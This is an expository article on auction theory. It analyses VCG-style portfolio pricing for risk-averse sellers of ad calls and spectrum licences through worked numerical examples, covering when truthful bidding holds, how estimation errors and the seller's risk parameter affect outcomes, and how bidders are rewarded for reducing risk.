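The unit-price formula overstates A's price in the third row, where C would hold a quarter of the ad calls if A were absent but gets nothing when A is present. The formula gives ½ × (10 + 7.5) = 8.75. But the cost of a slice rises from 7.5 to 9 over the first half of the ad calls, at which point C drops out, and then from 9 to 10 over the next quarter, so A's average price is 8.67. The seller can always use the full payment formula, which does not depend on who drops out.

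In the last row, A pays exactly 9, which is B's bid, even though the seller is still slightly risk-averse. Selling everything to A is just as risky as selling everything to B, so the risk participant's value is the same whichever of them wins. If the two differed in risk, the price would differ from B's bid. For example, if q is 0.1, A's variance is 4 and B's is 0, A still takes everything but pays 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.40, which is B's value plus the cost of the risk that A adds.

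### Other costs as participants

The same surcharge can cover costs unrelated to variance. *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (Stourm and Bax, 2014) studies an auction for one ad slot in which some ads irritate viewers and drive them away. The platform estimates each ad's cost in lost future revenue, subtracts it from the bid and ranks the ads by the result. The winner pays the runner-up's adjusted bid plus the cost of its own ad. A VCG auction would charge the same amount if it included an extra participant whose reported value for each ad was the negative of that ad's cost.

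In Stourm and Bax's example with ten advertisers, an ordinary second-price auction selects an ad worth 6.04 to its advertiser, who pays 5.57. The ad later costs the platform 2.20, which leaves it with 3.37. The adjusted auction selects an ad worth 4.50, but viewers slightly like it, so its cost is −0.09. The platform ends up with 3.84, and the winning advertiser's profit is 0.75 instead of 0.47. Stourm and Bax generated these numbers at random, and advertisers do not always gain from the adjustment. Stourm and Bax also show that advertisers as a group are more likely to benefit when more of them compete.

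Li and colleagues suggest adding the effect on viewers and the value of learning to the portfolio model. Showing a new ad may reveal that it has a high response rate, which would help the seller in later auctions. The seller would have to estimate both amounts, and errors in those estimates would add uncertainty.

Their most ambitious suggestion concerns governments that sell radio spectrum to phone companies. A government may want to raise revenue but also keep one company from dominating the market. It could add a participant whose report depends on how much competition would remain, and companies that preserved competition would then pay less.

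Li and colleagues do not specify what this participant should report, but one possibility is to adapt the three-offer example. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Suppose three companies value all the spectrum at 10, 9 and 8, and the competition participant reports minus 4 times the sum of their squared shares. The calculation is the same as for ad calls, so the companies get 0.458, 0.333 and 0.208 of the spectrum and pay 3.323, 2.333 and 1.406.

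Unlike an advertiser, a phone company also cares what its rivals win, which undermines this example. Kasberger (2023), in *When Can Auctions Maximize Post-Auction Welfare?*, models companies that use spectrum to lower their costs and then compete for customers. With three or more companies, a VCG auction in which each company bids only on its own share has a dominant strategy only if each is indifferent to how its rivals divide the rest. In the model, this requires every extra bit of spectrum to lower costs by the same amount, but engineering estimates suggest that the savings shrink as a company gets more. Adding a competition participant would not help, because the companies would need to bid on complete allocations, including their rivals' shares.

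In a spectrum auction, companies' bids would also include the value of keeping spectrum from competitors. *Allocating essential inputs* (Rey and Salant, 2019) studies an established company and a weaker challenger that compete on price. An ordinary VCG auction gives all the new spectrum to the established company, because protecting its lead is worth more to it than overtaking would be to the challenger. Consumers would pay the lowest prices if the new spectrum made the two companies' costs as equal as possible.

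Regulators usually deal with this by restricting the outcomes. Rey and Salant list caps on how much one company can hold, spectrum set aside for challengers, and discounts on challengers' bids. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided to reserve part of its 4G spectrum for a fourth national network operator. A discount is the closest of these to an extra participant, since it changes prices and leaves every outcome possible. Caps and reserved spectrum give firmer protection. In the three-company example, a company that valued the whole band at 17 or more would still win all of it, even with the competition participant included. A cap of one half would prevent this, however much the company bid.

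## When portfolio prices are truthful and when they are not

Li and colleagues prove that no advertiser in their portfolio auction can gain by misreporting its value. They use the general argument for Groves payments. An advertiser's bid affects its surplus only through the shares the seller chooses, and an honest bid leads the seller to choose the shares that are best for the advertiser.

Li and colleagues write the proof for a case where all the other advertisers are honest. It works in the same way whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. But the proof does rely on several other assumptions:

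1. The advertiser values every ad call equally, cares only about its average surplus, and bids under one name.
2. The seller finds the exact maximum.
3. The term hᵢ in the payment formula does not depend on the advertiser's bid. This is always true, because the seller calculates hᵢ with the advertiser's share set to zero, which removes its variance and covariances.
4. The variances and covariances stay the same when the advertiser changes its bid.
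5. The seller estimates the response rate correctly.
6. The seller fixes q before it sees the bids. For the outcome to be efficient, q must also match the seller's real aversion to risk.

### How a lower bid reduces measured risk

For an advertiser that pays per click, the variance changes with the bid. In the model by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, it is proportional to the square of the bid, so raising a bid by 10% raises the variance by 21%. Li and colleagues apply their prices to this model in an appendix, although their proof assumes fixed variances. The proof holds for advertisers that pay for every ad call, since their variance is zero whatever they bid.

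To see how much this matters, suppose the seller's q is 2 and only two advertisers bid. A is the same as before. A click is worth $2.00 to it, its response rate is 5%, and the whole day's ad calls are worth 10 to it, in hundreds of dollars. Its variance is 4 when it bids 10, so at a bid of b the variance is 0.04b², and a share a costs the seller 0.08b²a² in risk. B now offers a certain 4 for the whole day, click or no click. The seller maximizes

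ba + 4(1 − a) − 0.08b²a²,

which gives A a share of

a = (b − 4)/(0.16b²).

If A bids its true value of 10, its share is 6/16 = 0.375. B loses ad calls worth 1.5 and the cost of risk is 1.125, so A pays 2.625. The share is worth 3.75 to A, which leaves a surplus of 1.125. The table shows what happens with other bids from A.

| A's bid | Bid per click | A's share | A's payment | A's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
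| 5 | $1.00 | 0.250 | 1.125 | 1.375 |
| 6.4 | $1.28 | 0.366 | 1.904 | 1.758 |
| 8 | $1.60 | 0.391 | 2.344 | 1.563 |
| 10 (true value) | $2.00 | 0.375 | 2.625 | 1.125 |
| 12 | $2.40 | 0.347 | 2.778 | 0.694 |

A's best bid is 6.4, which raises its surplus by 56%. Its share hardly changes, and almost all the gain comes from the charge for risk falling from 1.125 to 0.439. The charge falls because the formula now assigns a lower value to each click, although A's clicks are as hard to predict as before.

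The same thing happens in the earlier example with offers worth 10, 9 and 8. Those calculations kept A's variance at 4 whatever it bid. If the variance is instead 0.04b², where b is A's bid, A can raise its surplus from 1.260 to 1.440 by bidding 8.13.

### Why a different payment rule is not enough

A's share peaks at a bid of 8 and then falls. By Myerson's lemma, no payment rule can make an allocation truthful if a higher bid can reduce the bidder's share.

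We can check this by comparing two cases, one where A values the ad calls at 8 and one where A values them at 10. If A bids honestly, its share is 0.391 in the first case and 0.375 in the second, a difference of about 0.0156. The smaller share would need to come with a discount.

- If the discount is more than 8 × 0.0156 = 0.125, the A with a value of 8 will bid 10 to get it.
- If the discount is less than 10 × 0.0156 = 0.156, the A with a value of 10 will bid 8 to get the larger share.

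No discount is both at most 0.125 and at least 0.156.

The seller has a sensible reason to cut A's share. When A's bid rises from 8 to 10, the expected value of A's portion rises from 3.125 to 3.75, and the seller gives up some of the possible increase in exchange for more of B's certain money.

In the three-offer example, A's share keeps rising until its bid reaches 12.88. If the seller knows that A's value is lower than that, it can keep the same allocation and replace the VCG charge with Myerson's payment. A would then have no reason to lie, but the seller would lose revenue because A would pay 2.93 instead of 3.32.

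### Repairs and what they cost

One way to restore the proof is to leave the advertiser's bid out of the risk measure. A formula that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use for a different purpose could do this by replacing the bid with the amount an offer would need to pay to be competitive. If the seller takes that amount from past auctions or from other bids, A cannot influence it.

The amount is hard to choose. If the seller used B's 4 in the two-offer example, it would conclude that A was so safe that A should get everything. But selling everything to A has a risk-adjusted value of only 2, while selling everything to B would be worth 4.

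The seller could also limit A's share in advance and otherwise ignore risk. A third approach is to keep the original allocation for A's bids up to 8 and treat any higher bid as 8. A's share then never falls as its bid rises, so Myerson's payments make truthful bidding optimal for A. The limit is twice B's bid, so A cannot change it.

The next table compares these repairs when A's true value is 10 and when it is 20. With full information, the best possible risk-adjusted value would be 5.13 in the first case and 6.00 in the second.

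| Repair | A's share (value 10) | A's payment (value 10) | Risk-adjusted value (value 10) | Risk-adjusted value (value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure risk as if A bid 8 | 0.586 | 4.10 | 4.77 | −12.00 |
| Measure risk as if A bid 12 | 0.260 | 1.82 | 5.02 | −0.32 |
| Limit A's share to 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.50 | 5.13 | 5.50 |
| Treat bids above 8 as 8 | 0.391 | 1.92 | 5.12 | 5.37 |

A risk measure that ignores bids does worst when A bids much more than the seller assumed, because the seller then gives A a large share without accounting for how much money is at stake. Limiting A's share avoids these large errors, but the limit of 0.375 works well here partly because it is the right share for a value of 10. Under the last two repairs, A also pays less than the 2.63 it would pay if it bid honestly under the original rule.

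These comparisons measure risk at A's true value, as the portfolio objective does. When A bids honestly under the original rule, it pays 7 cents per ad call instead of 10, so the variance of its actual payments is about half as large.

A similar problem occurs with ads inside AI-generated answers, where a higher bid can put a competitor ahead of the bidder and reduce the bidder's clicks. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful by Omission*, also solve it by restricting the allocation. Their auction randomly omits ads, with probabilities chosen so that an ad's chance of a click doesn't depend on its position. It then charges VCG-style prices on clicks and achieves at least half of the best possible total value.

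A seller can also ignore risk when dividing the ad calls and reduce it through payments, as Bojko and colleagues do for a fixed allocation. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2018) describes an auction by Esö and Futó in which each bidder pays the usual amount on average, but the payments offset one another so that the seller's total revenue is constant. Like other low-variance payment rules, this auction would still leave a seller of pay-per-click ads exposed to a low response rate.

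### When the response rate is wrong

As in the single-item auction, a wrong response rate leaves honest bidding optimal but can make the outcome inefficient. Suppose the seller estimates A's rate as p̂ but the true rate is p. The seller works out A's charge and converts it to a price per click using p̂, while A receives clicks and pays for them at the rate p. Both its value and its payment are therefore p/p̂ times what the seller expected:

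actual surplus = (p/p̂) × surplus calculated with p̂.

In the three-offer example with fixed variances, suppose A's true response rate is 4% instead of 5%. Its surplus from an honest bid falls by a fifth, from 1.260 to 1.008. The surplus from every other bid falls by the same proportion, so the honest bid is still the best. A doesn't need to know its response rate, only what a click is worth.

A's ad calls are really worth 8 in total, so A should get 29% of them, but the seller gives it 46%. If the cost of risk is unchanged, the risk-adjusted value is 6.88 instead of the 7.04 it would be with a correct estimate. The seller also collects about $266 from A instead of the expected $332.

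This result depends on the seller charging for actual clicks. If A had to pay the $332 regardless of how many clicks it received, an honest bid would leave it with a surplus of only 0.344. It could raise that to 0.510 by bidding $1.60 per click, which would correct for the seller's mistake.

The error must also be the same for every ad call. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (Wilkens and Sivan, 2010) uses a pay-per-click auction with imprecise click rates as its main example of fragile truthfulness. The earlier auction of two ad slots can show why. Advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and the slots bring 200 and 199 clicks an hour. Suppose the seller thinks the second slot brings only 100.

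- If everyone is honest, the $10 advertiser gets the top slot at a VCG price of $3 per click and earns 7 × 200 = $1,400 an hour.
- If it bids $3, it gets the second slot at $2 per click and earns 8 × 199 = $1,592.

The honest bids would have produced the right allocation, but the prices are wrong because they depend on how many clicks advertisers would have received in other positions, which the seller never observes.

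Wilkens and Sivan avoid this problem by calculating payments only from what happened. Their auction occasionally changes some of the bids at random so that it charges the correct VCG amount on average. The less often it changes them, the larger some payments have to be, which a risk-averse seller might find worse than the original problem.

Poor estimates can substantially reduce efficiency. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (2026) tests this in simulated auctions with six advertisers and up to three ads. When a typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.65, total value fell by about 10% of the best possible total. The simulation measured only value, not whether advertisers would gain by lying.

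### Why the seller may misstate its aversion to risk

The risk participant is supposed to report the seller's real q. A separate person in that role would have no reason to lie if they paid the VCG charge of 0.75 and received nothing else. But nobody pays that charge, and the seller who sets q also receives the advertisers' payments, which depend on q.

Suppose the seller in the three-offer example has a real q of 1, so it judges its revenue by the average minus the variance of what it actually collects. The table shows what it gets if it gives the auction a different q, assuming fixed variances and honest advertisers.

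| q given to the auction | Average revenue | Variance of revenue | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real) | 7.062 | 0.834 | 6.228 |
| ½ | 8.125 | 1.304 | 6.821 |
| ¼ | 8.625 | 1.913 | 6.712 |
| ⅛ | 9.000 | 3.240 | 5.760 |

The seller does best by setting q slightly below ½. This understates its aversion to risk, which raises the prices advertisers pay. If the understatement is small, the gain from higher prices outweighs the extra variance.

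Advertisers still have no reason to lie, provided the seller commits to q before seeing their bids. But the allocation is no longer efficient. Setting q to ½ lowers the portfolio's risk-adjusted value, measured at the seller's real q, from 7.792 to 7.667.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that sellers experiment with q to find the combination of revenue and variance they like best. With VCG prices, a seller that did so would settle on a q below its real one. Advertisers might also consider how today's bids would affect tomorrow's q, which the proof does not cover.

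*Robust Mechanisms for Risk-Averse Sellers* (2010) looks for truthful auctions that come close to the best result for every risk-averse seller at once, without asking for the seller's attitude to risk. This would help an auctioneer such as eBay, which sells on behalf of people whose preferences it doesn't know.

No single price is best for every seller. If one buyer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a risk-neutral seller should ask for ½. A seller with no use for more than 0.01 should ask for 0.01, because a sale is then almost certain.

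### Paying after the result is known

So far, the seller has estimated response rates without the advertisers' help. An advertiser may know more, for example from running the same ad on another website. If the seller asks for that information, it needs a way to get an honest answer.

The usual VCG argument no longer applies, because one participant's private information now affects what the outcome is worth to another. Economists call such values interdependent. *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) studies a version of this problem in which a customer hires one of several firms for a task, and only the firms know how likely they are to succeed. If effort costs nothing and an ordinary VCG rule pays firms according to their claims, every firm will claim it is certain to succeed.

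Porter and colleagues instead make the payment depend on whether the firm succeeds. In their example, the task is worth 210 to the customer:

| Firm | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Firm 3 gets the job. Without it, the best choice would have been worth 110, so firm 3 receives 210 − 110 = 100 if it succeeds and pays 110 if it fails. Its average profit is 19. If firm 1 claimed to be certain of success, it would win the job but receive only 81 for succeeding and pay 129 for failing. After its costs, it would lose 54 on average.

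Under portfolio prices, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a best choice for each firm whatever the other firms do. But when one firm can start only after another has finished, honesty is a best choice only if the other firms are honest too.

A price per click uses the same idea, since the advertiser pays according to actual responses. But it does not solve the problem for a risk-averse seller. In *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) prove that such payments guarantee honest reports only if each participant's value is the average of its values after success and after failure, weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, there are always some combinations of participants in which someone gains by lying.

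Variance does not meet this condition. Suppose A's offer will be worth either 8 or 12, and A knows the chance of 12 is p. The variance is 16p(1 − p), which is 4 when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. The seller bears the risk before it knows the result, but afterwards it sees only an 8 or a 12, and a single value has no variance to charge for.

A penalty for falling short of a fixed revenue target would meet the condition, because each result would have a definite penalty. The seller would have to calculate the penalty without using A's bid, or A could again reduce its charge by bidding less. A fixed target would also measure risk differently, because it would penalize a reliable offer that always paid less than the target.

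Payments set after the result is known can also help advertisers who are themselves risk-averse. Dughmi and Peres show how to change the payments in any auction that is truthful on average so that it is also truthful for risk-averse bidders, without changing the allocation. In the three-offer example, A would pay its full value of $2.00 for each click and receive a fixed refund of $126, its expected surplus, so its profit would be the same however many people clicked.

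The seller would receive the same average amount from A, but with a 38% higher standard deviation, because A would pay $2.00 per click instead of $1.45. Dughmi and Peres note that a risk-neutral seller would lose nothing from the change, but this seller divided its ad calls because it is not risk-neutral. The seller would also need to know the response rate to calculate the refund.

### When several bidders hold part of the information

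Sometimes no single participant knows how likely a task is to succeed. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, consider customers who have each hired the same firms before and can combine their experience, so that one who has seen a firm do ten jobs can learn from another who has seen it do fifty. Their mechanism needs only one round of reports, because everyone can observe whether a task succeeded and the payments can depend on that.

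*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that an efficient mechanism exists if participants can see how much they gained from the outcome before the final payments are made. Earlier work found efficiency impossible when participants' information was independent, but implicitly assumed that they could not observe these gains. In advertising, the final payments would have to wait until advertisers knew how much their clicks had earned.

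Chung and Ely (2019) explain in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that, without payments after the result, honest bidding in versions of VCG for interdependent values is only an equilibrium, generally not a dominant strategy, and that most of the many other equilibria are inefficient. With two bidders, the inefficient equilibria can be ruled out if each bidder's information affects its own value more than it affects the other's.

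The condition is stricter with more bidders. In a model where all bidders are alike, Chung and Ely find that a bidder's own information must matter more to it than everyone else's combined. Suppose each rival's information counts 0.4 times as much as the bidder's own. The condition then holds with three bidders, because the two rivals' information counts for 0.8 in total, but fails with four, because the total rises to 1.2. When it fails, reasoning about which bids make sense no longer leads everyone to the honest equilibrium. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) studies how much of the best total value an auction can still guarantee when the usual conditions on bidders' information fail.

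## Whether bidders who reduce risk are rewarded

Li and colleagues write that VCG pricing "reduces prices for advertisers who reduce publisher risk." The reward could be a lower price per ad call, a larger share of the ad calls, or a larger surplus. Advertisers care about surplus, which rises whenever an offer that holds a share becomes less variable, but the price per ad call often stays the same.

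All of this takes the variance as fixed when bids change. Otherwise an advertiser could cut its measured risk just by bidding less.

### What A gains from a lower variance

An advertiser's surplus is the best risk-adjusted value with its offer present, minus the best without it. The offer's own variance affects only the first amount. If that variance falls slightly and the shares stay the same, the cost of risk falls by q × wᵢ² times the reduction. Therefore

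rate at which surplus rises as variance falls = q × wᵢ².

In the three-offer example, q is 1 and A has a share of 0.458, so the rate is 0.21. Suppose A's variance halves, from 4 to 2. With unchanged shares, A's surplus would rise by 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. But the seller can do better by giving A more ad calls, now that they are less risky. It maximizes

10a + 9b + 8c − 2a² − 4b² − 4c²,

which gives A a share of 0.688, B 0.219 and C 0.094. The risk-adjusted value rises from 7.792 to 8.422, and A's surplus rises by the same 0.630, from 1.260 to 1.891. A pays 4.984 in total, which is still 7.25 per unit.

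A's average price stays the same because it is still midway between 4.5 for the first slice, which adds almost no variance, and 10 for the last. With lower variance, the cost of each additional slice rises more slowly, at 4.5 + 8w instead of 4.5 + 12w, so A buys more slices before that cost reaches 10.

| A's variance | A's share | A's unit price | A's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.275 | 7.25 | 0.756 |
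| 4 | 0.458 | 7.25 | 1.260 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 7.25 | 1.891 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 7.20 | 2.519 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 6.53 | 3.469 |

The price starts to fall only after C has dropped out and A has few ad calls left to gain. A limit on A's share has a similar effect. If A accepts at most 30% of the ad calls, halving its variance can't increase its share, and its unit price falls from 6.30 to 5.70.

When A's variance halves, only its rivals' prices change. B's unit price rises from 7.00 to 7.83 and C's from 6.75 to 7.50, because the ad calls they take would now be worth more to A. A therefore goes from paying the most per ad call to paying the least. Li and colleagues are right if A's price is compared with what other advertisers pay, but not if it is compared with what A paid before.

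A's price can also fall when A does nothing. If B and C each had a variance of 8 while A's stayed at 4, A would pay 5.25 per unit.

An offer that wins nothing gets no reward for becoming safer. When q × variance was 1 for all three offers, C had no share because another ad call was worth 8.5 to the others and 8 to C. Cutting C's variance to zero would not change these values. To win a share, C would have to bid more or move differently from A and B.

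### Costs that do lower the price one for one

The price falls by the full reduction in cost when the cost is a fixed amount per ad call and one advertiser wins everything. For example, in the auction for annoying ads, a winner that makes its ad less annoying keeps the whole saving.

Bax (2019), in *Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types*, shows how to collect such a cost from an advertiser that pays only for clicks. The seller subtracts the cost per view from the bid's expected value, then divides the cost by the click probability and adds the result to the price of a click. In the original single-winner auction, A's offer is worth 10 cents per ad call and B's is worth 9. If A's ad annoys viewers at a cost of half a cent per view, A enters the auction at 9.5 cents, wins, and pays $1.80 + $0.005 ÷ 0.05 = $1.90 per click. Fixing the ad would lower A's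 price to $1.80 per click.

Variance works differently because its cost grows with the square of the share. The seller gives a safer offer a larger share, which cancels the saving per ad call. Once A has the whole day, each further cut in its cost of risk lowers its price by the same amount, as in the single-winner auction.

Stourm and Bax give a reason to charge for annoying ads rather than ban them. If annoying ads are more effective, advertisers will make theirs as annoying as a ban allows, whereas a charge rewards every reduction in annoyance. The same argument applies to a publisher that refuses ads with too little data behind them.

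### Is it worth paying to become safer?

A can reduce uncertainty about its response rate by supplying more data. Its variance of 4 corresponds to about 475 earlier ad calls, so another 475 would roughly halve it. That would be worth $63 to A in a single day's sale, or 13 cents per test ad call, even if the test ads brought in no customers. (This leaves out randomness, and the chance that the test will change the estimated response rate.)

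A would therefore pay for the test if it cost less than $63. Below that price, the test also creates more total value than it costs, because A's surplus rises by the full increase in risk-adjusted value. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) credits Rogerson (1992) with the general result that, under VCG, an investment by one bidder is profitable if and only if it raises total welfare. The paper models investments that change a bidder's own value. The argument also applies to variance because the seller ignores A's variance when calculating the value the other bidders could have had without A.

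Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) prove in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns* that a mechanism which always chooses the efficient outcome leads bidders to invest efficiently beforehand if and only if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

But efficient investment doesn't necessarily make advertisers better off as a group. The next table compares the results when only A halves its variance with those when all advertisers do.

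| Who halves their variance | A's surplus | B's surplus | C's surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.260 | 0.667 | 0.260 | 7.06 |
| A only | 1.891 | 0.255 | 0.047 | 7.40 |
| All three | 1.021 | 0.333 | 0.021 | 8.13 |

The three advertisers are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the seller. Each gains by becoming safer, whatever the others do. But when all three do so, they all end up with less than they started with, even if the improvements are free, because the seller no longer needs any of them as much.

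Gopalakrishnan and colleagues asked whether some advertisers could gain by changing how they pay. With these prices, A could gain by paying for every ad call instead of every click. Its variance for the seller would be zero, and it would get the whole day for 6.53 and keep an average surplus of 3.469. But A would then bear the risk, because it would owe $653 whether its clicks turned out to be worth $800 or $1,200. If A disliked variance as much as the seller does, it would count that risk as a cost of 4 and would be better off paying per click.

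### Offers that do well at different times

Covariance, unlike an offer's own variance, changes the unit price directly. Suppose only A and B are bidding, with values of 10 and 9. Let each have a risk term of 4, meaning that q times its variance is 4, and let the cross term be q times their covariance. The seller maximizes

10a + 9b − 4a² − 4b² − 2 × (cross term) × ab.

Without A, B would receive the entire supply, and the marginal value of supply would be 9 − 8 = 1. The unit-price formula then gives A a price of ½ × (10 + 1) = 5.5 if the cross term is zero, and ½ × (10 + 1 − 2) = 4.5 if it is −1.

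| Cross term | A's share | A's unit price | A's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 6.50 | 2.042 |
| 0 | 0.563 | 5.50 | 2.531 |
| −1 | 0.550 | 4.50 | 3.025 |

A's share falls. The benefit of a negative covariance depends on a × b, which is largest when the shares are equal, so the seller moves a few ad calls from A to B. A still earns more because the lower price outweighs the smaller share. For small changes, each advertiser's surplus rises at a rate of 2q × ab as the covariance falls.

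B's price also drops from 5.5 to 4.5, which makes the discount expensive for the seller. Moving the cross term from 0 to −1 raises the risk-adjusted value by 0.494. A's and B's surpluses each rise by that full amount, because the benefit would vanish if either bidder were absent. The seller loses 1.00 in revenue and saves only 0.506 in cost of risk.

Such discounts are probably rare in advertising. Ads' results move together mainly because the seller estimates their response rates from shared data, and errors in those estimates will mostly go in the same direction. A bidder with an unusual ad is therefore more likely to avoid a surcharge than to pay less than the price for independent offers.

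### When the seller pays an advertiser

An advertiser that reduces risk enough can have a negative charge. In the earlier auction with q equal to 2, A's offer is worth 10 with a risk term of 8, and B offers a certain 4. The seller gives A 0.375 of the ad calls and B 0.625. B's share is worth 2.5 to B, and the others get 3.75 − 1.125 = 2.625.

Without B, A would have to take everything, which is worth 10 − 8 = 2 after subtracting 8 for risk. B's charge is therefore 2 − 2.625 = −0.625, so the seller gives B 6,250 ad calls and also pays it $62.50.

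This happens because Li and colleagues require the shares to add up to 1. If the seller could leave ad calls unsold when B is absent, it would give A only 0.625 of them, since any more would add more risk than value. That allocation is worth 6.25 − 3.125 = 3.125, so B's charge becomes 3.125 − 2.625 = 0.5. The allocation with B present is the same as before, but B no longer gets credit for sparing the seller from having to sell A the remaining calls.

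The rule that the seller must sell everything can lead to stranger results. Suppose B has no use for the ad calls and bids zero for them. The seller would still give B 3,750 ad calls to keep them from A, and would pay B $112.50 to take them. Leaving the ad space blank would also keep those ad calls from A, without the payment.

With unsold ad calls allowed, only an offer that is negatively correlated with the rest of the portfolio can have a negative charge. To prove this, start from the chosen shares, remove offer i, leave its ad calls unsold and change nothing else. The other advertisers have exactly what they had before. The cost of risk falls by

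q × wᵢ² × σᵢᵢ + 2q × wᵢ × Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the covariance between offer i and the rest of the chosen portfolio. The others' best total without offer i must be at least as good as this, so offer i's charge is at least the amount above. The first term can't be negative. If Cᵢ is zero or positive, neither can the charge.

According to the lecture slides *The VCG Mechanism*, the mechanism pays participants who "make things better for others by existing." The slides add that the seller won't pay out more than it collects if, for each participant, some outcome is available without that participant that leaves everyone else at least as well off. A seller that can leave ad calls unsold has such an outcome when there are no negative covariances.

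The seller can still pay a bidder whose offer is risky in itself if it hedges the other offers well enough. Suppose B's offer is again worth 4, but it now has a risk term of 2 and a cross term of −2 with A, a correlation of −½. The seller divides the ad calls equally, for a risk-adjusted value of 5.5, of which 3.5 goes to the others. Without B, the others could have had 3.125 if the seller left some ad calls unsold. The seller therefore pays B the difference of 0.375.

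A seller that never wants to pay bidders can calculate each bidder's charge by setting their bid to zero instead of removing them from the auction. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) does this in an auction where users of an AI model bid to have their requests served sooner. The paper measures a request's priority by the fraction of the queue it is ahead of. Removing a user shortens the queue and lowers the others' priority by this measure, so the platform would owe money even to users who bid nothing. If the user's bid is set to zero instead, their requests stay in the queue and no charge is negative.

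Nisan's version of Clarke's rule does the same for bidders with no negative values, because it searches over every outcome, including those that give the bidder something. In the portfolio auction, the riskless B would pay 0.5 under this rule even if the seller had to sell everything, and the hedge would pay 0.286.

Truthful bidding remains optimal under this rule, but the reward for reducing risk can be smaller. The comparison now includes B's low risk and its negative covariance with A, so B gets credit only for what its bid adds. An advertiser that invests in a safer offer would no longer always receive the full benefit.

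### What the reward costs the seller

In the three-offer example, the advertisers receive credits for lowering the cost of risk: 0.573 for A, 0.667 for B and 0.573 for C, or 1.81 in total. Without these credits, the same allocation would bring in 8.88 instead of 7.06. A risk-neutral seller would collect 9, so most of the difference in revenue between the two sellers comes from rewarding diversification.

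The gap widens when every offer becomes riskier. Let all three have the same risk term s, with independent results, and suppose the seller must sell everything. Solving for the shares and unit prices gives

| Offer | Share | Unit price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 + 1/(2s) | 9.25 − s/2 |
| B | 1/3 | 9.00 − s/2 |
| C | 1/3 − 1/(2s) | 8.75 − s/2 |

Multiplying each share by its price and adding the results gives

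revenue = 9 + 0.25/s − 0.5s.

This holds when s is at least 1.5, where C starts to receive ad calls. The total value of the winning bids, the sum of each share times its bid, is 9 + 1/s, which barely changes as risk increases.

| Risk term s | Value of winning bids | Revenue | Value given up, compared with 10 | Revenue given up, compared with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.50 | 8.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
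| 4 | 9.25 | 7.06 | 0.75 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 9.13 | 5.03 | 0.88 | 3.97 |
| 16 | 9.06 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 7.98 |

The fourth column shows the risk participant's charge, which measures lost bid value rather than lost revenue. In this example the charge cannot exceed 1, but the revenue loss in the last column has no such limit. In the last row, a publisher that used the charge to estimate how much revenue it lost by being cautious would get $94, when the actual loss was $798.

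Revenue reaches zero when s is just above 18, and at s = 20 the seller pays out $99 more than it collects. The seller can prevent this by leaving some ad calls unsold. At s = 20, it would sell only 67.5% of the day's ad calls and collect $306. Being able to leave calls unsold makes no difference in the first three rows, because if one of the three advertisers left, the remaining two would still want every ad call.

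The seller can't keep the same allocation and pay smaller rewards. Harris and colleagues cite a theorem by Krishna and Perry, which implies that zero-bid charges are the most profitable among truthful rules that choose the efficient outcome and leave no truthful bidder worse off. In the base example, an offer that bid zero would get no ad calls, so removing an offer leads to the same charges as setting its bid to zero. The most the seller can collect under such rules is therefore $706.

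Even so, this seller prefers the portfolio to selling everything to A at B's bid, because the higher average revenue would not make up for the extra variance.

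## Efficiency, revenue and stability

When bidders are truthful, VCG charges lead to an efficient outcome, meaning the greatest total value under the seller's chosen objective. This outcome does not necessarily maximize the seller's revenue or its risk-adjusted income. In the three-offer example, the best division has a risk-adjusted value of 7.79. The bidders keep 2.19 as surplus, and the seller gets 5.60 (revenue of 7.06 minus 1.46 for risk). The same seller earned a higher risk-adjusted income by understating its aversion to risk.

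Some gap between the winners' value and the seller's revenue is normal, because bidders need a reason to bid truthfully. But the gap can become so large that a losing bidder was willing to pay more than all the winners paid together.

### Two winners who pay nothing

Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a government selling two radio spectrum licences to three bidders. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and would pay $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The efficient outcome gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of $4 billion.

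If bidder 2 were absent, the other bidders could get $2 billion of value. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets a licence worth $2 billion, so bidder 2 pays the difference, which is zero. Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason. The government gives away two licences although bidder 1 offered $2 billion for the pair. If it had sold the pair as one lot, all three bidders would have been willing to pay $2 billion.

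The revenue is zero because the VCG formula sets each winner's payment by removing only that bidder. If either bidder 2 or bidder 3 were absent, the other would still keep bidder 1 from getting the pair. Neither winner therefore pays anything, even though together they deprive bidder 1 of a value of 2.

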